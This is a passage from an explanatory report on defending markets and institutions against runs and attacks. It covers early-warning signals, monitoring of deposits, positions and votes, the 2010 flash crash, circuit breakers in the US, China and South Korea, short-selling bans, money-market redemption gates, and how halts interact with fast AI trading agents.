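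Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, tried this on the British market for used cars. They measured electric cars' share of advert views on the website Auto Trader between 2018 and 2023. News such as a jump in fuel prices briefly raised that share. The share took more than six times as long to return to normal after a spike in June 2022 as after one in November 2020. The correlation and variance also increased. Boulton and colleagues took this as a sign that petrol and diesel cars were losing their dominance, and suggested that governments, firms and investors could use such signals to trigger the change. newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026) reports that researchers including Lenton have since found similar patterns in European and Chinese market-share data.

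The evidence is weaker than it looks. To rule out chance, Boulton and colleagues shuffled their readings at random, a method that treats the readings as independent. Diks and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for this kind of data. Boulton and colleagues also acknowledge that the sudden spikes in interest differ from the small random disturbances that the theory assumes.

*A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* proposes tracking such information publicly to encourage people to act. That makes sense when most of them want the change. For a bank or a currency peg, publishing the same information would show attackers when to strike. A supervisor can keep its own data confidential, but anyone can calculate these signals from share prices or blockchain records.

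Some defences don't require a warning signal. Du Plessis and colleagues note that if an action has no drawbacks and helps when a system tips, people should take it. A DAO can introduce a delay before votes take effect without first estimating how close it is to a takeover. Warnings matter more for measures with large drawbacks, such as raising interest rates or closing a market.

### Watching deposits and talk about banks

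An attack may leave no trace in a system's past behaviour, so defenders also watch the people who might carry it out. A bank can see withdrawals as they happen, and a central bank that runs a payment system can see large transfers the same day. Applied in real time, the rule that researchers later used to identify the bank runs of March 2023 would have flagged 22 banks in four working days, including Silicon Valley Bank about a day before regulators closed it.

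A day's warning can be enough if the bank has already arranged to borrow. The typical bank that suffered a run that March borrowed slightly more than it lost in deposits. It could do this only because it knew money was leaving. But any bank notices when its largest customers leave, so this does not show that more elaborate monitoring would have saved another bank. The Dutch authorities watched savers leave DSB for eleven days, and the bank still failed because it lacked capital and good collateral.

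Social media can show which banks are exposed before a run starts. The banks that people tweeted about most before the March 2023 run lost more of their value in it, so a supervisor could have listed them weeks ahead, though without knowing when trouble would start. Share prices would have been a poor warning signal. An alarm triggered by a fall of more than a fifth would have missed 13 of the 22 runs, and most of the banks it flagged would not have had a run. There is no good evidence that monitoring social media changed the outcome of any of these runs.

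### Watching positions and trades

In the European Union, investors must tell the national regulator when they have sold short 0.1 per cent of a company's shares, and the public learns their names at 0.5 per cent. The report is due by the afternoon of the next trading day, which is early enough to reveal a position built over weeks but too late for an attack that begins and ends in a day.

Publishing traders' positions can draw others into an attack, as in Corsetti and colleagues' model, or expose short sellers to a squeeze, as happened with GameStop. Reporting positions only to the regulator avoids both problems but relies entirely on the regulator's judgement.

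Hong Kong is the best example of officials changing how they defended a currency because they knew speculators' positions. In August 1998, they had worked out what the speculators were betting on, so they bought shares instead of relying on high interest rates. The currency peg held, though it might have held without the share purchases.

Exchanges also scan orders for patterns such as spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. They have complete records, but proving what a trader intended can take years. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, placed and cancelled huge orders in American share futures on 6 May 2010, the day of a sudden market plunge called the flash crash. The exchange had already questioned his trading that spring, but its surveillance did not stop him that day, and police did not arrest him until April 2015. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, though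 how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. Such surveillance may still deter other traders.

Unusual purchases of put options preceded most of the pseudonymous attacks that Mitts studied. An exchange that noticed such purchases could question the buyer before the price fell, but it couldn't tell from the purchases alone that a false report was coming.

### Watching votes and linked accounts

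On a blockchain, anyone can see large token purchases and new proposals, often days before a vote ends. Build Finance provides the clearest evidence that noticing them matters, because its members voted down the first takeover proposal but missed the second a day later. The seller of the automatic alert used at hyUSD says the alert also changed the outcome there.

An alarm that monitors accounts one at a time is easy to avoid, because a buyer can spread tokens across many. Investigators look for groups of accounts that received money from the same source, act at the same moments or post the same text. Social media companies use similar clues. In August 2023, Meta removed more than 7,000 Facebook accounts belonging to one Chinese influence campaign. According to Meta, the campaign had reached hardly any real users, so removing it probably changed little.

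Better detection could have mattered more at Compound, where Humpy's group narrowly won with more than twice the votes forum members expected. The transfers that linked its accounts were public, so members could have discovered how many votes the group controlled before the vote closed and looked for more voters to oppose it.

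## Trading halts, short-selling bans and redemption gates

The vote at Compound and the run on DSB took days, but a market can fall too fast for anyone to find out who is selling or why. Exchanges therefore stop trading when prices move too far, whatever the reason. Regulators have also banned short selling, and some investment funds can temporarily block withdrawals by closing a redemption gate. Like the suspension of withdrawals at a bank, these measures give people who see them coming a reason to get out first.

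### How a pause can calm people or frighten them

A trading halt gives traders time to check a report, which would have helped those who sold on the false AP headline of 2013. It also stops automatic selling and gives buyers time to notice that prices have dropped and bring in money. A fund that receives a margin call may be able to borrow cash in 15 minutes, but not in one second.

The cost falls on people who need to trade while the market is closed. Suppose that an investor expects to lose L per cent by being stuck during a halt, thinks a halt will happen with probability q, and would lose d per cent by selling now instead of waiting. Selling now makes sense if

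q × L > d

If L is 4 and d is 1, the investor sells once q, the chance of a halt, is above a quarter. The sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises q for everyone else. Researchers call this positive feedback the magnet effect because the threshold seems to attract the price. If a halt is very short, L is so small that hardly anyone has a reason to sell early.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

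American shares were already falling on 6 May 2010 when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. The company's program tried to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When other traders reacted to the selling by trading more with one another, the program sold faster.

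Many of the first buyers were intermediaries who hold contracts only briefly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the company wanted to sell. The fastest of them, high-frequency traders, bought as prices fell and then quickly sold about 2,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, the company had sold 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

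Over the next half second or so, the price fell by 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent. An account published by the SEC shows that the last 6 points of the fall took five milliseconds and came from stop-loss orders to sell about 400 contracts. At roughly $50,000 each, these contracts were worth about $20 million, or about half a per cent of the company's planned sale.

The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, as it does when stop-loss orders threaten to move the price too far. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market reopened with an auction, which sets a single price for all the waiting orders. The price steadied, began to rise, and was almost back to its earlier level by 3:08.

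Share trading had no such pause. The Dow Jones reached its low at 2:47, down 9.16 per cent from the previous day. The SEC notes that this fall was not enough to halt the whole market under the rules of the time. Some shares and funds had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and exchanges later cancelled them.

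### Did five seconds end the crash?

CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, credits the trading pause with bringing back buyers. In a separate account, it points out that futures and shares fell together until the pause, when futures stopped falling but shares did not. The comparison is useful, but futures usually move first, so shares might have lagged anyway.

The large seller provides better evidence. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the seller's program kept selling until 2:51, into a rising market. It still had more than half of its contracts to sell when the pause began, so the recovery did not depend on the selling ending. Buyers must have returned in large numbers. Prices were so low that they might have returned without a pause, and a single crash can't settle whether they would have. FOW's *US plan to prevent another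 Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short if there were real bad news.

In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) alleged that spoofing by the London trader Navinder Sarao had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash, though the official report had not blamed any spoofer. American authorities said that his fake sell orders were worth up to about $200 million that day and at times made up at least a fifth of all sell orders in the market. About five minutes before the pause, he switched off the program that placed them.

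Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a different paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, blame the state of the market combined with a large, badly executed sale. Fortune (2016) reports that they looked at trading by the millisecond and found it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash. The two positions can be reconciled, since his orders may have weakened the market by discouraging buyers, while the mutual fund company's much larger sale triggered the crash. Nobody has measured how much his orders contributed. The exchange's software could work without that information because it reacted to the price, regardless of who was selling.

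### Halts for the whole American market

The United States introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. In their first three decades, they stopped trading on only one day, 27 October 1997. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes how the Dow fell by 350 points that day, only 4.5 per cent, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After it resumed, prices fell quickly to the next threshold, a 550-point drop, and the market closed early. The market steadied the next day. Regulators then replaced the point thresholds with percentages and set them much further apart.

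| Market | First halt | Second halt | Closed for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (since 2013) | 7%, for 15 minutes | 13%, for 15 minutes | 20% |
| China (January 2016) | 5%, for 15 minutes | None | 7% |
| South Korea | 8%, for 20 minutes | 15%, for 20 minutes | 20% |

The S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the COVID pandemic spread. It closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 per cent on those days, so on the first three it finished below the level at which trading had stopped. It never reached the 13 per cent threshold.

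The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that on average share prices stabilized and selling pressure eased after these halts. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and financial firms wrote at the SEC's request, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Both groups were judging rules that exchanges run. Hui Chen, one of the critics, saw no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the threshold. He told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market "probably would have been fine without the trading halts". Neither side can show what prices would have done without the halts.

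The SEC (2022) approved the current rules in March 2022. It had questioned an earlier version that did not require exchanges to keep reviewing whether the design was still suitable.

### China's four days

China's trading halt rule took effect on 4 January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. If the main index fell 5 per cent, trading paused for 15 minutes, and if it fell 7 per cent, the market closed for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day, the second within seven minutes of trading resuming. It reached both again on 7 January, when the session lasted 30 minutes, including the pause. The authorities suspended the rule that day.

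After the first halt, shareholders could see that a further fall of two points would stop them from selling until the next day, so both q and L were high. In the American system, a second halt would have required a further fall of six points and would have lasted only 15 minutes.

China also had real bad news that week, as the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end. On 11 January, with no circuit breaker in place, the index fell by about 5 per cent but did not reach 7. One day is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the view that the rule made matters worse.

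### Is the magnet effect real?

In Chen and colleagues' model, the prospect of a halt can push the price toward the level that triggers it, even if nobody panics. Optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones, which is safe only while they can sell if things go wrong. Once the market is about to close, they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money, and the price falls until pessimists are willing to hold them.

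In a simplified version of the model, optimists value a share at 100 and pessimists at 90. If optimists hold nine tenths of the wealth, the share trades at about 99 in an open market. When the market closes, the price has to be one the pessimists will accept, so it drops by about 9. If each group holds half the wealth, the price starts at about 95 and drops by only 5. The less wealth pessimists hold, the further a halt can push the price down. The model also implies that regulators who study a period without halts will underestimate how often a new halt rule would stop trading, and may set the threshold too tight.

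The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) tests these predictions on E-mini trades between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached the next threshold, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. The test does not rely on the few days when a halt occurred. But markets usually become more volatile as they fall, so the pattern alone does not prove that traders feared a halt. The strongest support for that explanation is that volatility rose faster and faster near the threshold.

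The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders did the opposite in March 2020, holding back from aggressive selling just before the halts. This is also a weak test, because three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, after bad overnight news, which left little time for a rush to sell.

Evidence on price limits, which stop a share from trading beyond a set daily range, is also mixed. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed down near the limits, but it cites a study of the magnet effect (a rush to trade as prices near a limit) on the Tehran exchange, which found that institutional investors played the larger part. This suggests that a threshold can cause a rush, and that the size of the rush depends on how long people expect to be stuck.

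In Chen and colleagues' model, a halt harms people who trade to share risk but can help if much of the trading is irrational speculation. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests halting trading when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a set level, and finds in theory that this weakens the magnet effect.

### Limits on single shares

The flash crash led American exchanges to add limits for individual shares. Since 2013, a share has been able to trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band is usually 5 per cent either way. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. These limits would have prevented the worst trades of 2010.

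On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Most were exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single share. Specialist traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying one and selling the other. They could not do this reliably while some of the holdings were not trading or the fund itself might stop trading at any moment. About a fifth of these funds fell by at least 20 per cent, compared with about a twentieth of ordinary shares.

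Each halt may have been reasonable for the share concerned, but together the halts cut links that kept prices accurate. Exchanges later changed their rules so that a share's main exchange reopens trading with an auction before the others restart, and can delay that auction if too few buyers appear.

### Halts in 2025 and 2026

On 7 April 2025, the day of the false tariff headline, the exchange in Osaka paused trading in Japanese share futures. American shares had fallen about 6 per cent on the previous trading day, short of the threshold for a halt. They did not reach it in November 2026 either, when the S&P 500 lost 4.36 per cent on 5 November (日本時事新聞, *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ*, 2026) and 3.7 per cent on 20 November (NPR, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026).

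South Korea's market halted far more often. On 6 November, it fell by more than 8 per cent and halted three minutes after opening, the tenth halt of the year (The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026)). Investors were reacting to the fall in the American market hours earlier, so a magnet effect can hardly explain the drop.

These halts did not stop the decline. South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, was at about 6,212 at the time of a halt on 28 July, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). By 23 November it was at 4,211, about a third lower. Investors had come to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and a 20-minute pause does not resolve that doubt. The halts may still have helped if they prevented disorderly selling during the decline, but the level of the index is not enough to judge this.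 Chen advises setting wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile, and ten halts in about ten months suggest that 8 per cent may have become too tight for South Korea.

The Korean exchange also has a narrower measure, the "sidecar". When futures on large companies fall 5 per cent for at least a minute, it stops program trading for five minutes, while people can still trade (The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026)). On 15 October, sidecars did not prevent full halts on either of the country's two main markets. The smaller market stopped at 12:23 and the larger one at 12:38 (Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct, triggering consecutive circuit breakers* (2026)). For the 15 minutes in between, investors could sell Korean shares only on the larger market. That may have hastened the second halt, although both markets were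 already falling because of the same news.

### Short-selling bans

Regulators who think speculators are causing prices to fall can ban short selling while leaving the market open. The case for a ban is strongest for banks, whose depositors may be watching the share price. In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the SEC banned short sales of about 800 financial companies for three weeks. Many other countries followed.

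In *Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (2013), Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano measured the effects of these bans using data on 16,491 shares in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Countries started and ended their bans at different times and often covered only some shares, so Beber and Pagano could compare shares under a ban with similar shares that were not. The bans widened the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for small companies, and prices took longer to reflect news. The bans did not support prices, except perhaps for American financial companies, but the US government announced a plan to rescue the banks at about the same time, which could explain the difference.

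A short-selling ban can make a market less liquid because traders who stand ready to sell to any buyer often have to borrow the shares they sell. It also removes short sellers who would have bought shares back after a fall, when other buyers are scarce. Chen and colleagues add that a ban, like a halt, can make some investors less willing to take risky positions.

Beber, Pagano and two co-authors later found, in *Short-Selling Bans and Bank Stability*, that banks under the bans of 2008 and 2011 became more volatile and more likely to default than other banks. Regulators may have applied the bans to banks that were already in danger, so the researchers compared banks of similar size and risk. This only partly solves the problem, because regulators may know things about a bank that researchers don't. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that bans saved many banks.

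Christopher Cox, who chaired the SEC in 2008, said at the end of that year that its short-selling ban seemed to have done more harm than good. Regulators have continued to use such bans. Six European countries, including France, Italy and Spain, imposed them in March 2020 and kept them for about two months. South Korea banned short selling from November 2023 to March 2025, after finding that foreign banks had sold shares they had not borrowed.

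None of this rules out a ban against a proven attack. Goldstein and Guembel's argument for restrictions concerns firms that a low share price can damage, and the studies average over thousands of companies that nobody was attacking. A narrower American rule may be a better compromise. If a share falls 10 per cent in a day, then for the rest of that day and the next, short sellers can sell only above the highest price that buyers are offering. They can still bet against the share, but they can't push its price down by selling to one buyer after another.

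### Redemption gates

Money market funds hold short-term loans to companies and governments, and many investors treat them like bank accounts. After runs on these funds in 2008, the SEC let them charge a fee of up to 2 per cent on withdrawals, or stop withdrawals for up to ten working days with a redemption gate. From 2016, a fund could do either once it could turn less than 30 per cent of its assets into cash within a week.

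Marco Cipriani and three co-authors had already warned of the danger in *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (2014). In their model, investors who learn that a fund may soon restrict withdrawals leave before it can, even if they would have stayed in a fund without a gate. Leaving a money market fund normally costs almost nothing, so d in the condition for rushing is close to zero, and even a small chance of losing access to cash for ten days is enough to make investors leave.

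Investors could also see the threshold approaching, because funds had to publish their liquid assets every day. Suppose that a fund has assets of 100, of which 40 are liquid, and pays withdrawals from the liquid part. After withdrawals of w, the liquid share is

(40 − w)/(100 − w)

which reaches 30 per cent when w is about 14. If the fund starts with 35 liquid, withdrawals of about 7 are enough.

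In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew about 30 per cent of the money in funds that lend to companies and serve large institutions. Lei Li and colleagues, in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (2021), found that withdrawals were larger from funds closer to the 30 per cent liquid-asset threshold for imposing gates. Investors might also have worried about these funds for other reasons, but the pattern is what the theory predicts. No fund closed its gate, so the possibility of a gate seems to have been enough to drive withdrawals. Managers also avoided spending the liquid assets they held for such an emergency and sold longer-term loans instead, which added to the pressure on that market. The run eased after the Federal Reserve announced that it would finance purchases of the funds' assets.

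In July 2023, the SEC abolished these gates and the rule that tied fees to a fund's level of liquid assets. It required funds to hold more liquid assets and made institutional funds of this kind charge a fee when investors withdraw more than 5 per cent of the fund's assets in a day. The fee makes those who leave pay for the forced sales they cause. In the condition above, it raises d, whereas a gate raises L. An investor who expects many others to leave today therefore has a reason to wait, but some incentive to leave early remains because anyone who withdraws the day before pays no fee.

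A permanent limit on withdrawals creates less of a rush. Blackstone's property fund BREIT told investors from the start that it would normally pay out at most 5 per cent of its value per quarter. When requests exceeded the limit in late 2022, it paid part of each request, and by early 2024 it was meeting them in full. Investors still had an incentive to ask for more than they needed, but they could not avoid the limit by asking a day earlier.

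### Pauses for faster traders

The May 2010 pause, which looks best in this record, lasted five seconds and began because orders were running out, not because prices had fallen by a set amount. China's rule could trap investors overnight, and the money market gates could trap them for two weeks. In both cases, investors could see the threshold and try to get out before it was reached. The August 2015 halts went wrong in a different way, by stopping trading in some securities while closely related ones kept trading.

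A trading halt can stop even AI agents that act in milliseconds, because the exchange's software handles every order before it becomes a trade. But a visible threshold could be more dangerous among such agents, because they can all calculate q at once and sell before a person has noticed. That is a reason to base halts on signs of disorder, such as missing buyers, and to keep them short.

It is harder to say how short the pause should be. A program can place a new order within five seconds, but people need longer to check whether a story is false, which took minutes in the AP's case. Agents that share a model or a false report may also reach the same conclusion after the pause as before it, in which case the pause helps only if someone brings in new information or money, or if the agents' owners can intervene. A short automatic pause that becomes longer when buyers fail to return, as in the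 reopening auctions introduced after 2015, would suit both cases better than a fixed length. South Korea's sidecar stops only programs, but programs place many of the buy orders as well as the sell orders, so stopping both could leave human sellers with fewer buyers.

The bigger gap is the lack of coordination between venues. Even American futures and shares have no coordinated halt outside regular hours, according to *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a proposal by the trading firm Optiver. Cryptocurrency exchanges had none in October 2025. If one exchange halts alone, traders with positions there may sell on another, and an automatic liquidation system elsewhere may use the resulting price. A common halt would need one operator, or rules that every exchange accepts. Even a common halt does not remove the incentive to trade early. In the model in Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market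 Volatility* (1994), a halt that covers two markets still moves trading and volatility from the main one to the smaller one.

Someone could also trigger a halt on purpose, to trap others or to stop them from buying. In the last half second before the 2010 pause, sales worth about $55 million moved the E-mini price by more than 1 per cent, and most markets are much smaller. South Korea requires the price to stay past the threshold for a minute, which makes triggering a halt more expensive but also gives fast sellers another minute to sell.
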